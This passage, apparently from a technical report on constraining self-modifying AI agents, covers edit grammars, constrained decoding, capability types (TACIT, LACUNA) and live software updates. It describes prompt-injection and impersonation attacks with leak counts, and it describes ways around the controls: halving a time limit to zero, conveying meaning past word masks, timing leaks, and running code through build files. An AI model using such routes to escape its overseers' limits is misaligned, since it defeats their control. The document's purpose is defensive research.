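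Finding such claims is the difficult part. Nagy, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Automating Unrealizability Logic* that the grammar alone determines the structure of the proof, so only the claims have to be found. Their tool, Wuldo, took less than 80 seconds to prove that no chain of `if`s can always set x equal to y, after they supplied the claim that each program keeps x below some fixed bound. For simpler problems, it can sometimes find the claims itself, in a couple of seconds under ideal conditions. It can also reuse claims from earlier proofs, which made verification 1.96 times as fast. This would help a designer who changes one rule of an edit language and has to check the whole language again. Even 80 seconds is a short time for this check, since one proof covers every change that a proposer can write in the language.

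A synthesis specification must hold for every input, so a proof of unrealizability shows only that each program violates it on at least one input. If the specification is "the limit exceeds `cap`", unrealizability means that no expression exceeds `cap` for every value of `cap`. This is true even of the language with unrestricted addition, because every expression in it equals 0 when `cap` is 0. Yet `add(cap, cap)` exceeds every positive cap. The designer needs to prove that no expression exceeds `cap` on any input, which the claim {cap ≥ 0} limit {value ≤ cap} expresses.

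### Where the problem becomes undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. By Rice's theorem, almost every question about the behaviour of unrestricted programs is undecidable, and restricting programs to a grammar does not automatically avoid this. Kim and colleagues prove that unrealizability is undecidable even for grammars without loops. They take a simple computer with two counters, which can carry out any computation, and translate each instruction of its program into a grammar rule. Only the rule for the halt instruction sets a variable h to 1. A program in the grammar can therefore set h to 1 exactly when the original program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

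*What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for strings of bits, restricting the grammar can turn a decidable problem into an undecidable one. If any function with fixed-length inputs and outputs is allowed, the problem is decidable because there are finitely many functions to try, although there are $2^{2048}$ from one byte to another. If the user can supply an arbitrary grammar that includes joining strings together, the problem becomes undecidable, because the algorithm would have to work out which functions the grammar can produce, and the strings inside an expression can grow without limit.

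The problem is decidable when every value comes from a fixed finite set and the grammar generates program trees, like the grammars in this section. Caulfield and colleagues' algorithm lists the different functions that each grammar symbol can produce, adding to the list in rounds until a round finds nothing new. For example, suppose the grammar has the original three rules for the time limit, `cap` can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and `half` rounds down. The expression `cap` then gives the values 0, 1, 2, 3, `half(cap)` gives 0, 0, 1, 1, and halving again gives 0, 0, 0, 0. Further halving or taking a minimum only reproduces one of these, so the infinitely many expressions compute only three functions, none of which exceeds `cap`. The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible values grows, and a 64-bit `cap` would need tables with about 18 billion billion entries.

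Between these cases, a proof may exist even though no algorithm is certain to find it. Nagy and colleagues prove that every true claim about a set of loop-free programs has a proof in their version of the logic, given a way to settle the arithmetic statements that arise. Kim and colleagues had claimed this for programs with loops too, but Nagy and colleagues found an error in that part. When the body of a loop can vary, the newer logic treats the loop as if it could switch to a different body on every pass. It may therefore fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one.

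Undecidability is less of an obstacle for the designer of an edit language than for someone who has to analyse any grammar they are given. The designer needs a proof for only one grammar and can remove or weaken rules until the proof succeeds, as with addition above. However, the language then loses any useful expressions that depended on those rules.

### The assumed meaning of each operation

The proof about the time limit relies on exact meanings for `min` and `half`, and it covers only the number that the expression produces, not how that number is used. Suppose that `half` rounds down and that the program enforcing the limit treats 0 as "no limit", as many programs do. Repeatedly halving a cap of 60 gives 30, 15, 7, 3, 1 and then 0. After six halvings, the agent has removed its time limit, even though the expression never exceeds `cap` and the proof remains correct. The designer could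 exclude this case by also requiring a limit of at least 1, which means replacing `half` with an operation that never goes below 1 and requiring `cap` to be at least 1.

A small change in what an operation means can also invalidate the proof. The rule for averaging two limits is safe if `half` rounds down, but if it rounds up, averaging two limits of 61 gives 31 + 31 = 62, which exceeds a cap of 61. No expression for the limit determines whether the agent can start a background process that keeps running after the time is up, because that depends on how the operating system stops a task, which the grammar does not describe.

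So far, these methods have dealt mostly with small programs over whole numbers and truth values. Kim and colleagues leave recursive data structures, such as lists and trees, to future work. An edit language for a real agent also has to cover files, commands and text. A proof about free text, such as the four-settings agent's hint, would need an exact rule for how the language model responds, and nobody has one.

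## Constrained decoding: limiting what a language model can write

The proof about the time limit covers every expression in the grammar, so it helps only if the proposer cannot write anything else. Genetic programming can ensure this by building its trees from the grammar's rules. A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and its training does not guarantee that the text will fit a grammar. Constrained decoding guarantees this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the grammar's rules.

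### The masking algorithm

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is a fixed list. Ordinary generation draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws a special end token. Constrained decoding changes the draw. Call a text completable if some continuation, possibly an empty one, turns it into a text that the rule permits. At each step the algorithm does the following:

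1. It works out which tokens would leave the text completable. The end token qualifies only if the text is already complete.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. It renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It draws a token.

If $p(t \mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ after text $s$, and $V(s)$ is the set of tokens that pass the first step, the new probability is

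$$q(t \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in V(s)} p(u \mid s)} & \text{if } t \in V(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The grammar for the time limit allows only `cap`, `min` and `half`. Suppose the text so far is `min(cap,` and the model gives `add` a probability of 0.4, `half` 0.3, `cap` 0.2 and `60` 0.1. The mask removes `add` and `60` because no expression in the grammar contains `add` or a number. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, and renormalising gives `half` 0.6 and `cap` 0.4.

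Any output that finishes is in the language, whatever the prompt contained and however the model was trained. The proof is by induction. The empty text is completable, every step keeps the text completable, and the end token is available only when the text is complete. An output cut off by a time or token limit may not be in the language.

An ordinary compiler cannot carry out the first step because it checks only finished programs, as Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. It would reject `min(cap,` even though that is a good beginning. Their software also avoids testing the whole vocabulary. It draws one token, tests it, and draws again without it if the test fails. This produces the same probabilities as the mask, and the first draw passed 99.4 per cent of the time. When they tested every token in the vocabulary instead,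 every benchmark problem ran past the five-minute limit.

Constrained decoding software needs the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide them. Some providers have since added masking for JSON, a common format for structured data, to their systems. An operator who rents a closed model can therefore enforce only the kinds of rules the provider supports.

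### Patterns, grammars and types

The difficulty of the first step depends on the rule. The simplest rules are regular expressions, patterns such as "`retries=` followed by a digit from 0 to 5". Software can turn such a pattern into a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows labelled by characters. It then deletes every state that cannot lead to a finished text. A token is permissible if its characters trace a path through the remaining states. Because there are finitely many states, the software can work out each state's permissible tokens in advance.

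Grammars need more than this because they allow nesting. The text `half(half(half(cap` needs three closing brackets, and a finite set of states cannot count brackets without limit. A parser therefore keeps a stack of the rules it has started but not finished. There are infinitely many possible stacks, so no table can list them all. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) solves this by proving that the stacks that accept a given token form a regular language, so a finite automaton can read the stack and select a mask prepared in advance. For Java, Go, Python and JSON, this made generation almost as fast as unmasked generation. Preparing the masks is a burden when the grammar changes often, a problem that *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) addresses, but a fixed edit language needs the preparation only once.

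Types are even harder to enforce. Suppose a model writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. The mask should allow this, because the model might continue with `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string. But it must block `, 10)`, which would end the argument while it was still a number. To decide what to allow, the software has to check whether any series of operations can turn a number into a string.

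Mündler and colleagues answer this with a search over types. Each type is a point, and each operation is an arrow from the type it applies to to the type it produces. From "number", the arrow `.toString` leads to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". The search follows the arrows until it reaches the required type or runs out of options. Because some operations produce ever more complicated function types, the search could continue forever, so the software skips most types that are more complex than both the starting point and the goal. As a result, it sometimes blocks a valid token, but it never treats an unreachable type as reachable.

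This search is part of a prefix automaton, an automaton in which every reachable state can lead to a finished program, so any text that has a state can be completed. The automaton creates its states as it goes, because each one has to record the variables declared so far, their types and the type that the current function must return. In one test, a model wrote a function to find the largest divisor of a number, with its only `return` inside a loop. For some inputs, the loop would end without returning anything. The automaton did not let the model close the function there, and the model added `return 1`.

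### What type constraints did to the code

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Only 6 per cent of the compilation errors were syntax errors, and nearly all the rest were type errors. When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints removed on average 75.3 per cent of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 52.1 per cent on MBPP. A perfect syntax mask would have removed 9.0 and 4.9 per cent respectively. Type constraints also increased the number of programs that passed their tests by 3.5 per cent, and by 37 per cent when the models repaired programs that did not compile.

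Mündler and colleagues measured these gains under favourable conditions. The software covers only part of TypeScript, so they first let each model write freely, kept the result if it compiled, and used type constraints only to replace the programs that failed to compile. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same software on the same models with the constraints always on. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed all their tests. The Biagiola figures are for the least random of three sampling settings.

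| Model | Mündler and colleagues: free | Types after a failure | Biagiola and colleagues: free | Types always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

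Free writing did better in every comparison across all models, settings and both sets of exercises, except for two where the difference was not statistically significant.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to constraints that exclude valid programs. For example, TypeScript lets a function call another that appears further down the file, but the constraint software does not. In one exercise, an unconstrained model called the function `isPalindrome` before defining it. Under the constraints, the model could write `is` but not `isPalindrome`, so it used the existing function that fitted, `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number, and produced a program that compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until it reached the time or length limit. The constraint software would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote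 without constraints.

Biagiola and colleagues trained two of the models further, rewarding them for writing programs that the constraint software accepts, which helped somewhat. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, against 82.0 for free writing. For the smallest Gemma model, the gap between constrained and free writing almost closed, but only because free writing got worse.

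In their second experiment, which is closer to an agent editing its own settings, the models wrote configuration files in TOML, a format simple enough for a mask to allow every syntactically valid file. With that mask, the smallest model matched the reference file exactly 48.1 per cent of the time, up from 31.3. The largest, Qwen3-Coder-Next with 80 billion parameters, stayed at 62.5 because it rarely made syntax errors even without the mask. Biagiola and colleagues then forbade single features of the format. Forbidding comments did no harm, but forbidding the optional space before an equals sign cut the largest model's score from 62.5 to 1.9 per cent, and nearly all its attempts hit the limit on time or length.

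That rule still allowed every possible setting, because `retries= 3` means the same as `retries = 3`. The harm a restriction does can thus depend more on the model's writing habits than on how much the restriction rules out. A safety restriction is meant to exclude some valid programs, so its designer can't avoid this problem by making the mask complete. But the designer can choose a notation the model already writes fluently and check that the mask rarely intervenes on harmless changes.

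### Distortion

A mask that excludes only forbidden texts still changes which permitted texts the model tends to write. Suppose an edit language lets the model make the log more detailed but never less. Each proposal starts with either `log` or `retries`. Without the mask, the model starts with `log` 90 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of those proposals continue with `less`, which the language forbids. It starts with `retries` the other 10 per cent of the time, and all those proposals are valid.

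Both `log` and `retries` can begin an allowed proposal, so the mask leaves their probabilities alone at the first token. After `log`, the mask blocks `less`, so the model has to write `more`. As a result, 90 per cent of the proposals are `log more`, which the model would write less than 1 per cent of the time without the mask.

The natural alternative is to condition on validity, which means keeping the model's own proportions among the valid proposals. The model's probability of writing `log more` is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and its probability of a valid `retries` change is 0.1, so the share of `log more` should be

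$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 0.08.$$

| | `log more` | `retries` changes | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Conditioning on validity | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in a real model. They prompted Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 per cent, because the model started with 0 about half the time and the mask then allowed only 00000.

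The correct probabilities need one more factor. Let $c(s,t)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after text $s$ and token $t$, would end up with a valid text. Conditioning on validity then means drawing each token with probability

$$q^*(t \mid s) \propto p(t \mid s) \cdot c(s,t).$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.01 for `log` and 1 for `retries`. Masking treats any $c$ above zero as 1. Computing $c$ exactly is usually impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and calculating each probability takes many runs of the model.

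Park and colleagues call sampling from the conditioned distribution grammar-aligned decoding. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid texts. It is exact, but in the example it needs about nine attempts for each valid proposal, and for a strict grammar it may need far too many. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns from each text it produces. After writing `log more`, it records that the mask removed 99 per cent of the probability after `log` and lowers its estimate of $c$ for `log` from 1 to 0.01, so the next draw has the right odds. Learning takes much longer when there are many invalid continuations because, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, the method has to encounter each error before it can correct for it.

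In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate $c$ in advance. They let the model write 1,000 texts freely for each grammar, note which are valid, and train a small predictor on the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation, the predictor adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens that the mask allows, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid. On logical expressions and database queries, this brought the output four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of the finished text.

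None of these remedies changes how safe the edit language is, because the set of permitted texts stays the same. They make the proposals more typical of the model, which is desirable if the model's judgement is sound. But if the model tends towards harmful changes, it will then also favour the harmful changes that the language permits.

### Does masking damage reasoning?

Researchers also disagree about whether constraints make models worse at solving problems. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models were less accurate when they had to reason in a fixed format such as JSON instead of free text. They attributed the loss to weaker reasoning under the constraint.

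*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proved that some loss is unavoidable if the grammar leaves no room for reasoning. Suppose the question is whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, and the grammar allows only 0 or 1 as the output. The model then has to answer in a single step. In one step, a model with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a circuit can compute if its depth stays the same however large the network of links is. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no such circuit solves this problem. A model that can write out intermediate steps can solve it, because the text serves as working memory.

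The remedy is to add a section for reasoning to the grammar, before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this restores what the model can compute, while the answer still has to fit the original grammar. Their method, CRANE, switches between unconstrained writing for the reasoning and constrained writing for the formal parts. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives on problems in mathematics and logic. The limit in the theorem would also apply to a model that answered in one token without masking, so it is not specific to masking.

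Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that earlier comparisons did not separate the effect of the mask from the effects of the different prompt and answer format that came with it. They varied these separately in eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. When Qwen3-4B had to join the last letters of eight names, reasoning inside JSON lowered its accuracy by about seven points, but adding a mask did not lower it. The model got 15.3 per cent right when the prompt asked it to reason inside JSON, and 15.8 per cent when a mask also enforced the format. When it could reason freely and put only the answer in JSON, it got 22.4 per cent without the mask and 22.8 per cent with it.

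The most consistent gains came from "validity constraints", which use knowledge about the answer itself. When a question gives four names, for example, the answer must have exactly four letters. Enforcing this raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 53.6 to 71.0 per cent. In a typical case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint made it supply the missing letter. Constraints on the reasoning had mixed effects. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 per cent.

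Some of the other gains reflect how answers were scored more than how well the models reasoned. Gemma2-9B went from 0 to 86.7 per cent on school mathematics in JSON, mainly because almost none of its unconstrained answers were in the exact format required. The scoring counted JSON inside the usual Markdown code markers as a failure, although a line of code could have removed them. The comparisons in which nearly every answer was readable, such as the one with eight names, are better evidence that masking itself does little damage.

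Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer, provided that the mask permits the answer and that the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. Let $Z_i$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $i$ on the way to answer $y$. Each renormalisation divides by one of these totals, so

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \ge P(y),$$

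because no $Z_i$ is greater than 1.

This result is consistent with the distortion in the log example. For `log more`, the totals are 1 and 0.01, so masking multiplies its probability by 100. For a `retries` change, every total is 1, so the probability stays the same. If a `retries` change is the right one, the model proposes it 10 per cent of the time with masking, the same as when writing freely, so the theorem holds. Conditioning on validity would raise that to 92 per cent. The theorem compares masking with a single free attempt, where an invalid answer counts as a failure. Someone who can discard invalid attempts and try again has a better option than either.

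The theorem is also consistent with the losses in TypeScript. It assumes that the mask permits the correct answer, and the program with `isPalindrome` broke that assumption. It also doesn't cover a model that reasons under the mask, because the mask changes the reasoning. Sathi and Tiwari (2026), in *ORDER*, found that robot plans got worse when a grammar constrained every token, whereas fixing only the opening helped. Distortion or a lack of room for reasoning could explain this.

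Accuracy tests score an invalid answer the same as a wrong one, but the two have very different consequences in self-modification. A harness can discard an invalid proposal with no effect on the agent, while a valid but unwise proposal goes on to the gate and may become permanent. Masking turns invalid proposals into valid ones, so it can send more bad changes to the gate even while it raises the share of proposals that are good.

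### What the mask guarantees about a self-edit

The mask's guarantee, like the type guarantee in genetic programming, does not depend on how the proposer behaves. The proof that no expression exceeds `cap` still applies even if text on a hostile web page has led the proposer to try to remove its time limit.

However, a parser that checks the finished proposal provides the same guarantee and is much simpler. The mask mainly avoids attempts that the parser would have rejected. It makes sense to use both, because masking software has faults too. In Biagiola and colleagues' experiments, 0.69 per cent of the constrained programs were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens. If a separate parser makes the final check and also rejects unfinished proposals, the masking software does not have to be part of the trusted base.

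The work on reasoning suggests letting the proposer think in free text and constraining only the change itself. The harness then has to discard the free text, because saving it in the agent's memory would be a lasting change that no grammar had restricted.

These restrictions apply to the form of a change. If the edit language includes a free-text field, such as the four-settings agent's hint, the mask can enforce the quotation marks around the text and perhaps its length. It can also block particular words, but this does little to stop the model from expressing a particular meaning. Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative while a mask blocked both of those words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still gave the right verdict 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent without the mask.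 The researchers see this result as promising for filtering prohibited content, but it also shows how easily a model can convey the same message in the words that remain.

Type constraints have a similar gap. Suppose an agent's code includes a function `deleteFile` that takes the name of a file. The call `deleteFile("audit.log")` is well typed, because the name of the log is a string like any other. TypeScript's types describe the values a program passes around and do not record which files a function may delete.

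## Programming languages in which forbidden effects cannot be written

An effect is something a program does beyond computing a result, such as deleting a file, sending a network request or starting another program. Some languages, unlike TypeScript, let a program delete a file only if it holds a special value that it cannot create itself. If types record which effects each piece of code can cause, the compiler can reject code with a forbidden effect before any of it runs.

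### Object capabilities

An object capability is an unforgeable program value that grants permission for an effect. Code can use one only if other code that already has it passes it on. Suppose the harness gives an agent's code a value `notes` that stands for one file. The code can call `notes.delete()`, but it can't delete the log, even if it knows the log's name, because it has no value that stands for the log. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed such values in 1966. Miller, who wanted separately written programs to cooperate without damaging each other, wrote the standard modern account, *Robust Composition* (2006).

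Code that has an object capability can also pass on a weaker version of it. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) gives the example of a program with a stored number that must always be even. If the program gave untrusted code the storage cell, that code could write a 3 into it, so the program instead passes on a function that only returns the cell's contents. A harness can protect its log similarly by giving the agent a value whose only operation is to add an entry.

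Object capabilities don't prevent an effect if the language offers another way to produce it. A single global `deleteFile` function would let any code delete files without a capability. The ability to write to arbitrary memory would also defeat the protection, because code could then construct a capability it was never given.

Object capabilities alone also leave some effects hidden. Suppose the agent writes a function to shorten a confidential text. The function takes a string and returns a string, but it may also contain a network connection the agent obtained earlier and use it to send the text elsewhere. In most languages, the function's type is the same whether or not it does this.

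### Types that list permissions

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capture checking, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3 in which a value's type lists the object capabilities the value may use. If `f` is a file, a function that writes a string to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means the function returns nothing of interest. A function whose type lists no capabilities, such as `String -> String`, is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot cause an effect.

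In their system, TACIT, an agent acts by submitting short Scala programs, and TACIT runs only those that compile. Files in designated secret folders arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent has no means of opening. The wrapper's `map` operation applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again, and it accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val secret: Classified[String] = readClassified("key.txt")

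secret.map(s => s.length)              // compiles
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })     // does not compile
```

The function in the first call to `map` only computes a length. The function in the second call would copy the secret into the file `f`, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{f} String` and rejects the call, because `map` requires a pure function. The compiler includes `f` in the type even if the program would never reach the line that writes to the file, so it also rejects some harmless programs. If the agent tries to print the secret, it sees only `Classified(****)`.

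TACIT still lets the agent do useful work with secrets. The agent can send wrapped text to a trusted model on the local machine, which returns a wrapped answer that the user can read through a separate channel. For example, an agent that runs on a cloud model can have confidential contracts summarised without the cloud model seeing them. A sandbox could not enforce this, because the agent has legitimate reasons both to read the files and to call the cloud model, and the data would leak by passing from one permitted operation to the other.

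Capture checking also limits how long a permission lasts. When the agent asks for access to the folder `/data`, TACIT supplies an object capability `fs` that is valid only inside one block of code. If the agent tries to keep it by returning a function that uses `fs` later, the program does not compile, because the function's type would have to mention `fs`, which does not exist outside the block. In this report's terms, using `fs` after the block is therefore inexpressible. Opening the wrong file is expressible but contained, because the compiler does not work out which files the code will open, but the library checks each path at run time and stops the program if the path lies outside `/data`.

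### The features that had to go

Ordinary Scala has several features that let code lose track of an object capability. TACIT therefore compiles agents' programs in a "safe mode" that bans them:

| Banned in agents' code | Reason |
|---|---|
| Unchecked type casts and pattern matches | A cast could relabel a function that writes to `f` as pure |
| The module `caps.unsafe` | It offers ways around capture checking |
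| `@unchecked` annotations | They turn off some of the compiler's checks |
| Reflection, which finds and calls parts of a program by name at run time | The types do not record these calls |
| Global objects and functions that are not themselves written safely | They could cause effects that no type lists |

The last rule excludes even the standard global print functions. TACIT could not ban exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because any program can run out of memory or divide by zero. But an exception inside `map` could leak the secret in its error message, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can keep in the wrapper.

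Some library code needs the banned features. For example, a cache that stores earlier results has to change a hidden variable, which is an effect. A programmer can exempt such code by marking it `@assumeSafe`, but then has to verify it by other means. Each exemption enlarges the trusted base, which already contains the compiler, the runtime, the local model and the library that provides object capabilities. Odersky and colleagues point to machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but there is still no proof that safe mode as a whole delivers its guarantees.

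### What the types prevented and what they cost

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords, access keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets, either directly or by posing as someone with authority, such as an administrator in an emergency. Two models went through all 131 trials with the wrapper and again with secrets as plain strings. The table counts the trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

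| Model | Type of attack | Leaks with types | Leaks without types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection (120 trials) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user (11 trials) | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Prompt injection (120 trials) | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user (11 trials) | 0 | 8 |

Without the types, 98.5 per cent of Claude's trials and 91.6 per cent of MiniMax's ended without a leak. MiniMax did badly against malicious users, but the averages obscure this because nearly all the trials were injections, which rarely worked on either model. The perfect scores with types are weak evidence of strong protection, since 131 trials could easily miss a rare hole. The compiler gives a better reason for confidence, because it applies the same rule to every program, whatever led the model to write it. With the types on, Claude still completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary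 tasks and MiniMax 90.0 per cent.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public collection of injection attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, messaging and travel. Only one of 1,926 attacks counted as a success. In that trial the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review into which the attacker had inserted another hotel's name. The loss in completed tasks varied widely. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53 per cent of the office tasks, compared with 81 per cent for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks sensitive data while the program runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64 per cent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1 per cent.

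On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer format of the results and the compiler's error messages, so the restriction itself probably did not cause the gains. The agents still had every tool they needed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. The difference is only five bugs and could be chance, but the researchers suggest that the work relied on shell commands that are awkward to express through TACIT.

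The guarantee has three stated limits. The agent can still produce wrong results. It can also leak information through timing, for example by making a pure function run longer when the secret starts with a certain letter. Finally, Scala's types no longer apply once the agent starts an external program, so Odersky and colleagues suggest permitting only specific safe commands, such as `sbt`, Scala's build tool. But `sbt` executes code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can use it to run almost anything.

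### Filling a gap in a running program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same type system to code that can define the agent's own control flow. When a LACUNA program reaches the call `agent[T](task)`, a model writes code to run in its place, which must produce a value of type `T`. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had typed it there, so it can use only the variables, tools and object capabilities available at that point. The code may contain further `agent` calls, so the model can design its own loops and divide up its work.

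LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole before running it. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but it writes a correct subtraction followed by a line that returns text. Python would carry out the subtraction before reporting the error. LACUNA rejects the code without running any of it, so the balance stays at 100 and the model tries again with the compiler's error message. A self-modifying agent needs the same protection against half-finished edits.

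LACUNA also allows a simple kind of self-modification, in which the agent rewrites its own skills. A skill is a function such as `reviewPR`, which takes a set of code changes and returns a review. The agent can write a new function with the same name and type, and later calls will use the new version. If that type is pure, no version of the skill can write to a file or send the code elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a programming pattern, and their benchmarks do not measure whether agents improve by using it.

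LACUNA's results are weaker than TACIT's. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent with LACUNA and 90.0 per cent with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but the model solved about 55 fewer tasks with LACUNA. The compiler rejected 22.4 per cent of the model's code on the shop tasks, whereas in TACIT's τ²-bench runs at most 7.9 per cent of programs needed another attempt. The models and designs differ, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the types from the difficulty of writing code that fits into a running program.

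Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks also succeeded against LACUNA. An agent that is allowed to send messages can be tricked into sending the wrong one, and the types do not prevent this. Zhao and colleagues note that the protection is only as strict as the permissions the developer supplies at each gap.

### When an update is safe to apply

TACIT and LACUNA mainly check what an agent does. An older literature on updating programs without stopping them is relevant to changes to the agent itself. It began with systems such as telephone exchanges and payment processors. *Dynamic Software Updating* (Hicks, Moore and Nettles, 2001) defines an update as new code together with a state transformer, a function that converts the running program's data for the new version. The system it describes type-checks both before loading them.

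Even a well-typed update can go wrong if it is applied at the wrong moment. Suppose a function adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and an update copies the counter's value, 7, to the new version. If a call to the old function has started but has not yet added its 1, it will raise the old counter to 8 while the new one stays at 7. If the counter tracks how many of its allowed steps an agent has taken, the agent gains an extra step. No algorithm can find the right moments for every program, so Hicks and colleagues have the programmer choose in advance the points where updates may happen. In their test program, a web server, this point was in the main loop, between rounds of handling requests. The verifier caught several faulty updates to the server, but it also had a bug, which they could not fix without a shutdown because the verifier was in the trusted base.

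Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues (2005), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, worked out exact conditions for an update that also changes the form of the data. Suppose that an agent stores its notes as plain text and wants to turn each note into a record with a text and a date. The update may go ahead if:

- all the new code is well typed in the updated program;
- each function or variable that it replaces keeps a compatible type, so the remaining code can still use it;
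- it includes a function that converts the existing notes;
- no old code that has yet to finish will treat a note as plain text.

Unfinished code may still pass notes along without looking inside them, but it must not, for example, search a note for a word, because it would find a record where it expected text. Stoyle and colleagues can check this condition when an update arrives, or analyse the program in advance to find points where it always holds. In the file server vsftpd, the analysis found 325 such points among 700 candidates. Stoyle and colleagues also proved that a well-typed program stays well typed after every update that meets the conditions.

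An agent that restarts for each new version has no code partway through running, which satisfies the last condition, but it still has to convert its saved memory. Live updating is also practical. *Practical dynamic software updating for C* (2006) reports updating several servers live through three years' worth of releases, with each update applied in less than 5 milliseconds. *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (2025) still identifies preserving data and choosing when to update as the main difficulties.

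A well-typed new version can still behave badly. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) therefore looks for conditions under which two versions of a program have the same inputs and outputs. Requiring identical inputs and outputs would be too strict for self-improvement, which is supposed to change what the agent does.

Capture checking suggests a condition between the two. If types list permissions, replacement code with the same type as the original cannot use any additional object capability. New functions can use only the capabilities that existing code passes to them. If the agent cannot edit the code that first hands out object capabilities, no series of well-typed updates can give it a permission it did not have. Updates that change types, however, can move permissions between parts of the agent. For example, an edit could pass a network connection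 from the part that downloads software to the part that reads private email. Neither Odersky and colleagues nor Stoyle and colleagues tested this combination of their methods.

### Changes that come with a proof

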